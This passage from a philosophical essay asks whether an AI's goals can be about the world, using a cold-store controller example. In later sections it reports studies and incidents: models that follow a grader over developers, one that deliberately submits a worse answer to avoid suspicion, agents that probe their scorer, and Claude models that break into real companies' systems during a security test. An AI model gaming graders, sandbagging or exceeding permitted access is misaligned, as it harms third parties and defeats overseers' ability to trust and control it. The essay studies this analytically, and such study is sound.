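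If the critic still denies that the model's variable represents the room's temperature, they are doubting whether the controller's descriptive states have distal content. If those states do, the controller's goal has the same content. Similarly, a nurse who wants the vaccines to stay cold can only want this through her own idea of the vaccines, but nobody infers that she wants something to happen to her idea.

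### Pointing a machine at the world

Even if a goal about the world is possible, engineers need some way to produce one. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an agent meant to put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button whenever she sees an apricot there. This works as long as only a real apricot will get her to press it. A more capable agent might make a fake apricot, take over the button, or interfere with the signal between the button and itself.

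The entry turns this into a toy problem. Let $E_1$ be the outcome people want, $R$ the reward, and $E_2$ some other feature of the environment that stays at zero during training. While $E_2 = 0$, the reward matches the outcome exactly ($R = E_1$). Later the agent gains new abilities, $E_2$ can change, and some values of $E_2$ produce reward without $E_1$. In the cold store, $E_2$ could be ice on the sensor, and the new ability could be control of a humidifier. The problem is to find a training method that produces an agent that keeps pursuing $E_1$ and uses its new abilities to do so more effectively.

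Researchers could teach the agent not to tamper with its reward, or teach it to identify which cause of its inputs they care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the entry, expected the second approach to hold up better if someone else interfered with the reward. In the cold store, for example, a controller that had only learned not to ice the sensor might leave ice that formed by itself. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes a teacher showing a strawberry to an AI's webcam. She needs to convey that a strawberry is one of the causes of the image, not that the arrangement of pixels is a strawberry. An AI that learned the latter might put a picture of a strawberry in front of its camera.

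Demski considers a more direct method, which he calls model-utility learning. The system first learns a model of the world just by predicting its observations. Separately, it learns to sort states of the model into good and bad from examples that people have labelled. If it is supposed to build bridges, it should then reject a plan to play itself a film of bridge-building, because the plan involves no bridge. The method also still works when the model changes. If a controller's model comes to distinguish the temperature of the air from that of the vials, engineers can use the old examples to fit the labels to the new model.

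Demski objects that another hypothesis will always fit the examples used in this method at least as well. The system might learn the category "situations that people labelled as bridges in this system's training data" instead of learning what a bridge is. More examples couldn't correct the error, since people can't label the same example as both a bridge and not a bridge. He suggests asking people about imaginary cases, including worlds where nobody labels anything. That might separate the two categories, but people would have to understand the system's model well enough to judge the cases.

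This is a version of the disjunction problem that matters to engineers, and it has the same limits. A system that fits the labels may still learn the wrong goal, but it won't necessarily learn the strange category. Whether it does depends on what else its training favours.

### What people's own goals are about

So far the engineers' goal has looked clear, and the difficulty has been passing it on to the machine. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human goals raise a similar difficulty. People care mostly about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People also want these things to actually be a certain way, not just to believe that they are. For example, someone can want a missing friend to be happy even if they never find out whether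 the friend is.

However, latent variables belong to a person's model of the world, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what would satisfy her goal. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model, and what makes them correspond. An AI that was supposed to help her would need an answer, because it would make bad predictions if it adopted her model, and her goal might not be defined in a better one.

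A goal can be about something real even when the model behind it is mistaken. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. If one of them wanted to keep caloric out of a storeroom, we would say a cold storeroom gave him what he wanted, because the pattern he was tracking was real even though his account of it was wrong. Wentworth makes a similar point about trees. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree tells you about others, so the concept refers to something that doesn't depend on human minds.

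The hospital's goal also involves a latent variable, since the hospital wants potent vaccines and no instrument in the store measures potency. If the controller's model represents the temperature of the vials but not their potency, the controller can have a goal about the world, but not the hospital's goal. An agent, whether the controller or a hospital manager, can have goals only about what its model represents.

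### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued against premise 2 in 2022. He pointed out that a reward strengthens whichever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations are probably about rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm. The robot doesn't need to have any state about reward for this to happen. It may later learn that pressing a button produces reward, but that knowledge won't make it press the button if its goals are all about rubbish.

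Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but this did not become most people's main aim in life. Similarly, if nobody can ice the sensor during training, selecting for good readings also selects for a good temperature.

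This refutes premise 2 as a general rule. But if a training process favours both goals equally, engineers have no reason to expect it to produce the one they want.

Others have questioned how many systems the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some programs plan by predicting how much reward each course of action will bring and choosing the one that brings the most. AIXI does this by definition, and so would a cold-store controller that simulated the next hour for every power setting. Turner had mainly discussed algorithms that adjust a network without this kind of search. The dispute is partly about wording, since "the target" can mean what the learning algorithm increases or what the trained network pursues, and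 these may differ.

Language models raise another difficulty for Turner, because they are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already reason about reward, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-directed systems more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce them spontaneously.

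Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by an AI safety organisation, argues that if reward is a plausible goal for a trained model, several similar goals are too. A model might seek reward for a whole episode of training, or it might seek the return on each single action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

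If developers give one reward at the end of each episode and don't discount it, these two goals lead to the same behaviour. A model might also seek to have developers select and deploy it, regardless of the reward it gets. That goal is about what people will do, so even some of the goals that would do best in training on a signal are not about the signal.

Reward is also not always one of the agent's inputs, although the original argument assumes it is. AIXI receives its reward as part of its observation, but a language model typically doesn't, because separate software calculates the reward after the model has produced its answer. If such a model aims at reward, it aims at something other than its inputs, either a number elsewhere in the computer system or the verdict of whatever produces that number.

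### Satisfying the test instead of the task

A grader is a program, often another model, that scores a model's answers. Researchers have recently tried to test whether models aim to do the task or to get a high score from the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one transcript they chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

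Such transcripts are weak evidence, like the greenhouse controller's explanation of its settings, and a model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs and observed how the behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. They used training because the model might have disbelieved the same information in a prompt or recognised the test.

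They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

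The researchers found a similar trend with harmless preferences about coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations. Over training, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, the models' responses changed comparatively little over training, so the models had not just become generally more suggestible. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

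These results support a cautious version of premise 2. Training on a grader's verdicts can produce a model that follows the grader when the grader and the developers disagree. When they agree, as Højmark and colleagues point out, such a model behaves exactly like one that wants what its developers want, just as the two cold-store agents behave alike when neither can ice the sensor. But the effect varied between tasks, and the method can't tell whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't identify any mechanism inside the model that could properly be called a goal. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* explicitly defines a motivation only as a way of predicting what a system will do.

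But the results don't support the conclusion that a machine's goals can only be about its inputs. Both copies received the same prompts, but they had learned different things about a grader's preferences. If we describe the late version as having a goal at all, it was to satisfy that grader. Højmark and colleagues also report a case from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its reason, that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", concerns what other people might come to believe.

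The same issue arose in an unplanned incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry by staff of the evaluation organisation METR and of Redwood Research, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying more to learn how their scorer worked than to find the answers to their tasks.

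If the agents had the goal that the investigators attribute to them, it was a goal about a thing in the world, although not the thing their developers had in mind. The score is only a number, but an agent that merely wanted to receive the word "passed" could have written it in its own notes and read it back. These agents had to find out how the scorer worked, which is a fact about a particular program running somewhere else. A cold-store controller with a similar goal would study the software that audits its temperature logs and neglect the compressor. The investigators' account of the motive is still an inference, and it relies partly on what the agents wrote about their reasons.

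## Acting on the world through a data channel

A cold-store controller can pursue whatever goals it has only by sending numbers to a compressor. It receives numbers from a thermometer, some of which depend on what it sent earlier. Many philosophers think causal connections like these help determine what an internal state is about, but they disagree about which connections matter. Artificial agents differ greatly in which of these connections they have.

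### Four degrees of connection

Developers can train a system on records of the world, such as text and photographs. The system may also receive live input while it runs, and its outputs may change what it receives later. Developers can also train it on the results of its own actions.

There is a fairly exact test for whether a system's outputs change its later inputs. Suppose we could force the system to produce any output we chose. Its outputs affect its next input $o_{t+1}$ if there are two outputs, $a$ and $a'$, for which

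$$P(o_{t+1} \mid do(a)) \neq P(o_{t+1} \mid do(a'))$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that we make the system produce $a$, instead of waiting for it to do so. This rules out mere correlation, such as that between a forecast of rain and a wet street. But even a bare text predictor passes this test, because the software adds each token it picks to the text that the model reads next. So we should also require the effect to run through something outside the system, such as a compressor or a person who replies.

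| | Trained on records | Live input | Outputs change later inputs | Trained on results of its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | yes | no | only its own text | no |
| Chatbot | yes | users' messages | through users' replies | partly, through people's ratings |
| Language agent | yes | logs, web pages, tool results | yes | if developers trained it with its tools |
| Robot trained on perception and action together | yes | cameras, joint positions | yes | if training includes its own attempts |

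The robots Coelho Mollo and Millière have in mind are Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. If such a robot only learned to reproduce movements that people had demonstrated, its training would resemble that of the S-model, which learned to continue recordings of people's senses and muscles. The training would differ if the robot's own failed attempts to pick up a cup also changed its weights.

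A system can have some of these connections without the others. The fixed loop has live input and affects its own later readings, but nobody trained it. The reinforcement learner has learned from the results of its actions but never from anything people wrote.

Theories of content differ on which columns of the table matter. On Kripke's account, a chain of earlier speakers connects a name to its bearer, so training on records might be enough for a text predictor's word "Paris" to refer to the city. On Dretske's account, a state has to carry information about what it represents. Old records carry plenty of information about Paris but almost none about the temperature of Cold Room 2 this morning, so a state about that temperature needs live input. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state's content depends on what shaped the state, so training on results can matter a great deal, while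 connecting a thermometer afterwards adds less. Searle thinks none of the columns matters.

Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's reflections, also rejects the whole approach. He argues that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. He is right about the thermometer, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a network's states can have content, not that the network understands anything. Stegemann also does not explain what gives a brain's states their content if causal relations can't.

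Whether or not feedback affects content, it lets a system detect when something has gone wrong. If a language agent turns up the compressor and the readings keep rising, it has evidence that the command failed, but a text predictor that writes the same command gets no such evidence.

### The brain in a vat

Putnam's best-known example is a group of brains that have spent their whole lives in a vat. A computer sends their nerve endings the signals that a normal life would produce, and adjusts them in response to what the brains send back. The vat exists by chance, and no one in this universe has ever seen a tree. The brains still seem to see trees, and they use the word "tree" among themselves just as we do.

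1. A word refers to trees only if its use has a suitable causal connection to trees.
2. No tree has ever affected these brains, or anyone they learned the word from.
3. So their word "tree" does not refer to trees.

Putnam suggested that the word "tree", as used by the brains in a vat, might refer to trees "in the image", to the electrical impulses that cause the brains' experiences, or to the program features that produce those impulses, rather than to real trees. The argument depends on the brains' history. If someone had put an ordinary adult's brain in the vat last night, her word "tree" would still refer to real trees this morning.

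The brain in a vat receives live input, affects its own later input and has learned from the results of its actions all its life. A text predictor does none of this, but it has learned from text written by people who have seen trees. If Putnam is right about reference, the text predictor's word "tree" might refer to trees even though the brain's does not. So more interaction doesn't guarantee reference, which also depends on what the system is connected to.

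David Chalmers argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that a brain that has always been in a vat has largely correct beliefs about its world. Its thought that there is a tree ahead is about something in the computed environment, and is true if that thing is in the right place. Chalmers therefore treats the idea that we live in such an environment as a hypothesis about the underlying nature of physical reality. If it were true, trees would still exist, but computation would underlie physical processes, our minds would be separate from those processes while interacting with them, and beings outside physical space and time would have created physical reality.

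In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers says that most of our beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation. The restriction to perfect simulations matters for the cold store. Suppose a reinforcement learner has only ever been connected to a simulator that computes the air temperature in each room but contains no vials. Its states might be about the simulated air, but its environment would contain nothing for a state about vials to represent.

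Both philosophers hold that a thinker who receives only signals can still have thoughts about something. But they start with a brain and assume that it can think, so a defender of premise 2 can accept everything they say about brains and still deny that a controller's states are about anything.

### Moving a thinker without telling it

Engineers can train a controller in a simulator and then install it in a real store. An activation that responded to a simulated door during training then responds to a real one. Philosophers have discussed similar changes in people since Tyler Burge introduced "slow switching" in 1988.

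Suppose someone moves Oscar, without his noticing, from Earth to Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. According to PhilPapers' *Externalism and slow switching*, his word "water" still refers to H₂O just after the move, but externalists often hold that it comes to refer to XYZ as he goes on living there. They disagree about what happens to his old concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, the default view is that a new concept replaces it, while Burge and others think he could keep the old concept and acquire a second one that he can't tell apart from it.

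The cases were meant to raise a problem about self-knowledge, since Oscar seems unable to tell which liquid he is thinking about. Burge replied that Oscar's thought "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the thought that water is wet, whatever its content, so he can't be wrong about what he is thinking. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, calls this answer the inclusion view.

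Paul Boghossian objected in 1989 with an argument about memory. Suppose Oscar later learns that such moves happen, but not when. He can't say whether he was thinking about H₂O or XYZ on a certain day last year, yet he seems to have forgotten nothing. Boghossian concludes that if Oscar doesn't know now and has forgotten nothing, he didn't know then either. Someone who thinks that one concept replaced the other can reply that Oscar lost the knowledge without forgetting it, because he no longer has the concept he would need to express it. Richardson complains that both sides have overlooked what scientists have learned about memory.

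When the controller's activation comes to be about the real door depends on what fixes its content. If selection does, and nobody trains the controller after installing it, the activation keeps the function it acquired in the simulator. If selection fixes content and the controller continues to learn, the activation may gradually acquire the function of indicating the real door. If its users' purposes fix its content, the change happens when they put it to work, as it did for the soft-drink machine in Panama. Engineers might also say that the simulated door stood for the real one all along, since that was why they built the simulator.

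An engineer could not find out which room a language agent's goal was about by asking the agent. It might write "I am trying to cool Cold Room 2" in both the simulator and the hospital. If Burge's answer extends to machines, both reports could be correct, because each would have the same content as the goal it reported.

### Real systems in a simulated exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. Three different models got into the real systems of three organisations.

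The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic at first attributed most of this to a false belief, because the models had repeatedly described real systems as parts of the exercise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) revises that explanation. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. Its researchers had since replayed the transcripts from various points, changed the evidence the models saw, and compared what the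 models did next.

Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system. When researchers showed separate copies of it each result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. When stronger evidence appeared just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. It gave up its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the system was live and not a replica, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

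For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the company was real. After the incident, researchers cut off its transcript at various points in the attack and asked it whether the company was real. It answered yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Most often it guessed that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it acted on the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

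Replays make the research model's decision to stop look less impressive. When restarted from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped with a fictitious company name in place of the real one. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time.

Anthropic was studying its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Other language models graded many of the answers. The replays began partway through a harmful course of action, which may have made the models more likely to continue it. Still, the experiments are better evidence than the models' written reasoning alone, because they test whether a stated belief affected what a model did.

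### What the models intended

If these models can intend things, did they intend to enter a real company's system or a simulated one that did not exist?

Anscombe pointed out that a man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank. His single act is then intentional under the first description but not the second. Donald Davidson made a similar point about Hamlet, who stabs the man behind the curtain without knowing that it is Polonius. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although there is only one killing.

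Philosophers also distinguish an intention about a particular object from one that involves only a description. Let $I(\ldots)$ mean that the agent intends something to be the case, $T(x)$ that $x$ is a target in the exercise, and $E(x)$ that the agent enters $x$. An intention that involves only a description has the form

$$I\big(\exists x\,(T(x) \land E(x))\big)$$

An agent can have this intention even if there are no targets at all, just as someone can intend to catch a ghost. An intention about a particular object has the form

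$$\exists x\, I\big(E(x)\big)$$

Here there must be an actual thing that the agent intends to enter, though the agent may be badly wrong about what it is. In this sense, Hamlet's intention was about a particular man, Polonius.

By the time the models were inside the real systems, they were sending commands to those systems and using the replies to choose further commands. The same kind of connection made the Leeds agent's goal a goal about the room in Leeds. So if the models intended to enter anything, they intended to enter those particular systems, whatever they believed the systems to be.

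The case of Mythos 5 shows how such an intention can begin. Mythos 5 released harmful software meant for the fictional company, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic points out that when Mythos 5 released the software, it did not know that one of the affected companies existed. It therefore had no intention about that company in particular until it later used what the software had sent back to get into the company's systems.

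The models' intentions may still have been partly about the fictional targets, just as Oscar's word "water" still refers to H₂O on the day he arrives. The real company that Opus 4.7 attacked had nearly the same name as the fictional one. When the model repeated the name from its instructions, the name plausibly still referred to the fictional company. But "this site", in its reasoning about what to do next, referred to the real company's site. The model could have had an intention about each and wrongly thought that entering the real site was a way of carrying out its task.

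Its overall goal was to find the hidden information, which in this test was the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. Searching the real company's records could not have revealed that name. Its actions on the real system were therefore a means to a goal that concerned the fictional company.

The remaining question is under which descriptions the models acted intentionally:

- Opus 4.7 entered a real company's system intentionally under that very description, since it had recognised that the company was real. If it also thought that it had permission, it did not intentionally enter the system *without permission*.
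- If Mythos 5 believed what it wrote, it intentionally entered what it took to be a simulated system, and did not intentionally enter a real one.
- The research model took the machines it attacked for targets that the organisers had set up for other competitors. It stopped when it recognised a real company.

The description of Mythos 5 is the least secure, because its behaviour hardly changed when it began to write that the target might be real. This suggests that the simulation was not its reason for going ahead, though it may still have believed in it. Similarly, Hamlet would have been mistaken about who was behind the curtain even if he would have stabbed anyone hiding there. A person who continues while aware that she may be harming someone takes that risk without necessarily intending the harm, and Anthropic accordingly calls the behaviour reckless. Its researchers also found signs in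 the model's activations that it may have had doubts it did not write down, though they consider these signs inconclusive.

### Whether contact requires a body

Defenders of an embodied view of the mind would say that none of these agents was really in contact with anything. An animal moves and senses at the same time. When it turns its head, what it sees changes, and when it pushes a branch, it feels the branch resist. On this view, things have meaning for an animal through this continuous interaction between its body and its surroundings, and a system that exchanges messages with a server has no such interaction.

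But people also act through messages. A technician in Bristol could run the cold store in Leeds by screen and keyboard without ever having been there. When she reads 8.7 and types 0.8, she intends to cool the vaccines in Leeds. The operators of a Mars rover can intend to drive it round a particular rock, even though each signal takes several minutes to arrive and their exchange with the planet is therefore not continuous. If acting through a channel of numbers prevented intentions about what was at the far end, neither the technician nor the operators could have these intentions.

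A theorist of embodied cognition can answer that the technician draws on past bodily experience. She has felt cold air, carried boxes and opened refrigerators, and perhaps she could not understand the readings otherwise. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the claim to say that a body is needed to acquire certain concepts, not each time someone uses them. That raises the question of whether the concepts could be acquired another way. Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text, is a hard case for anyone who says they could not, though he does have a human brain.

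In his comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's reflections, Wojciech Kryszak defends a more limited version of the embodied view. He asks why they considered a body and several senses separately, when even the simplest bug has both and uses each to guide the other. A camera without an arm, or an arm under another program's control, may add little. When the two work together, a robot whose hand closes on nothing can discover that the cup it saw was further away than it looked. But a language agent can make the same kind of discovery when it sends a command, finds that the reading has not changed and tries something else. The robot also gets a far richer stream of results, which arrive quickly and are difficult to fake. That could make its states more precise and more reliable, but it is harder to see why it should determine whether those states are about the world at all.

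### Agents inside their environments

In the numbers-only argument, a machine stands apart from the world and exchanges numbers with it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that would fit this description. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call this type of agent dualistic, and AIXI is an example.

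Emmy, a character in "Embedded Agency", is part of the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than the environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same materials, so it can alter her, and she can alter herself. She has no well-defined input and output channels. Every real controller is in Emmy's position. The cold-store controller gives off a little heat, loses power when the store does, and has a memory that a technician can rewrite.

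Even the idea of choosing an action becomes difficult for such an agent. To compare its options, it might calculate the probability of an outcome $B$ given each action $A$:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \land B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't do $A$, then $P(A) = 0$ and the formula divides zero by zero. A controller that was sure it would never switch off the compressor couldn't use the formula to work out what would happen if it did. The $do(a)$ notation avoids the division, but it assumes that we can change the agent's output and leave everything else as it was. That is easy for Alexei, whose button presses come from outside the game. Emmy's decision is one more event in her environment, and Demski and Garrabrant regard how to define such a change for her as an open problem.

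All of this means that premise 1 describes only the connections that engineers designed, though it doesn't show that an embedded machine has states about its surroundings, since a refrigerator is embedded too. The Anthropic incidents included connections that nobody had designed. In a fourth incident, which came to light later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried eight times to end the task with a command that did not work. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, and in the company's records it found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. If so, some of one agent's input was another's output, which reached it by a route that nobody had designed.

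## How to tell whether a system has a goal

An engineer can know every connection between a controller and a cold store without knowing whether the controller has the goal of keeping the vaccines cold. To find out, she can study how it behaves or what happens inside it. Philosophers disagree about which kind of evidence matters, and researchers have developed tests based on each.

### The intentional stance

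We can predict what people and animals will do by working out what they probably believe and want, and assuming they will act sensibly. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. It works much better than predicting their behaviour from their physical construction, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and usefully. He did not require any particular kind of internal state.

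This standard is easy to meet. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a goal does, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is too low" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. For a neural network that plays the board game Go, the intentional stance is clearly better, because a mechanical description would mostly be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and quite informative to an opponent.

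Dennett accepted that thermostats have goals on his theory, and thought that no sharp line separates them from people. Critics often reply that a theory with this result must be wrong. The fixed loop in the cold store also has a goal by Dennett's standard, but saying so adds almost nothing to what we know from its short rule.

A more serious worry is that whether a system has goals seems to depend on who is predicting its behavior. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. They wouldn't need to think about beliefs and goals, so it might seem that, for them, people have none. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone uses it. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, they can predict every movement of his fingers and throat. But he could have placed the same order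 with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. The pattern they miss is what all these ways of placing the order have in common.

A cold-store controller might respond to an open door, a warm delivery and a weak compressor with different commands, all of which bring the room back to 5 °C. This pattern doesn't depend on who is observing the controller. But Dennett also accepted that people can find different patterns in the same behaviour, and his account doesn't determine which goal a system has when two goals predict its behaviour equally well.

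### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length, and the machine finds one that starts the same way as the current conversation and replies with the next line. It could talk as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If he was right, behaviour alone can't guarantee that a system has a mind.

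We can make the same objection about goals. Suppose someone makes a table of the command a trained controller would send after every possible history of readings. A machine that only consults the table would behave exactly like the trained controller. We could therefore predict both equally well by taking the intentional stance, even though nothing in the second machine works out how to keep a room cold.

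Nobody could build such a table. With one reading a minute and 100 possible readings, a table for one hour would need $100^{60} = 10^{120}$ rows, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make the same point about storing all of GPT-3's possible outputs. So when a real machine responds well to histories that nobody has prepared it for, we can be fairly sure that it calculates its responses. This makes behaviour good evidence in practice, but it doesn't answer Block's question of whether the right behaviour is all there is to having a mind.

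A defender of Dennett can say that the table does contain a real pattern, inherited from the controller that someone used to fill it in. That seems true, but it also suggests that the original controller explains the pattern.

### Goals as internal causes

Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske hold that a system has a goal only if it has an internal state that represents the outcome and helps to cause the behaviour in the right way. The lookup table has no such state, so on their view it has no goal.

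This requirement is sometimes no harder to meet than Dennett's. The fixed loop stores the numbers 4 and 6, which cause it to switch the compressor off and on. If they represent temperatures, the loop has an obvious candidate for a goal state. In a trained network, engineers may not know where to look for one. Representationalists usually add that a goal must combine with beliefs, so that the same goal leads to different actions when the beliefs change. The loop's two numbers hardly do this, since each only marks where one fixed response begins.

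*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews theories of belief and desire in order of how much internal structure they require, and concludes that language agents can have both according to almost all of them. Smith and colleagues, who follow Dennett, think that an explicit internal representation may be enough for belief but isn't necessary. Their example is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's play. But the program may choose each move by searching through possible continuations, without any part of it representing discovered attacks as such. Similarly, a controller might keep the vaccines cold very reliably without any single state that represents that outcome.

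The philosopher Patrick Butlin bases agency on learning instead. He argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, because they learn from feedback to produce outputs that do well over a series of interactions with their environment. Systems that also use a model of the environment to search ahead may be capable of what he thinks we can reasonably call acting for reasons. On this account, the reinforcement learner in the cold store has a better claim to agency than the fixed loop, which has learned nothing. A learner that also simulated the next hour for each power setting would have a stronger claim still. But this doesn't settle which goal such a system has, because it may learn from reward and end up pursuing something other than reward.

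### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau and colleagues turn the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer considers two kinds of explanation for what a system has done. A "device" explanation is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" explanation says that the system pursues a certain goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device explanations, and $M_g$ the same for the agent explanations. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

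$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

One test of this used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons. Under the device rules, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was directly ahead, while in the agent explanations the triangle was heading for one of the balloons.

| Behaviour | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
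| Going in circles for 25 steps | device | over 100 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it led to a balloon that was hard to reach and that no simple rule about walls would have led to. So a system can be bad at achieving a goal and still clearly have it. Mistakes can also mislead the observer. When the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to another, the device explanation fitted better until the researchers allowed for agents changing their goals.

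Orseau and colleagues call the result subjective, because it depends on which explanations the observer considers and how likely each seems before the evidence comes in. An observer who had not thought of balloons as possible goals would have seen only a strangely complicated device. This limits the method when nobody knows what goals a system might have. But observers with different starting assumptions can still agree once the evidence is strong enough, so the answer isn't arbitrary.

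### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. They use the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe to show that doing the optimal thing is not enough for having a goal, since the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

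In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but there is ice on the floor, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three quarters of the time. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will try to go left.

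More formally, let $\tilde{D}$ be the policy and $\tilde{X}$ the mechanism that turns actions into results. The policy adapts to the mechanism if there are two versions of the mechanism, $x$ and $x'$, for which

$$P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{X} = x)) \neq P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{X} = x'))$$

Kenton and colleagues add a way to separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so it must have cared about its position only as a means. They also check that a system stops adapting when its actions have no effects, because a system that kept adapting would not be doing so for the sake of those effects.

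Suppose a technician rewires the compressor in the cold store so that higher settings produce less cooling. The fixed loop still sends the highest setting when the room is warm, so the room gets warmer and the loop fails the test. A thermostat whose heater starts to cool fails for the same reason. But an engineer who knew about the wiring would have written the opposite rule, so the loop passes if we count its design process as part of the system.

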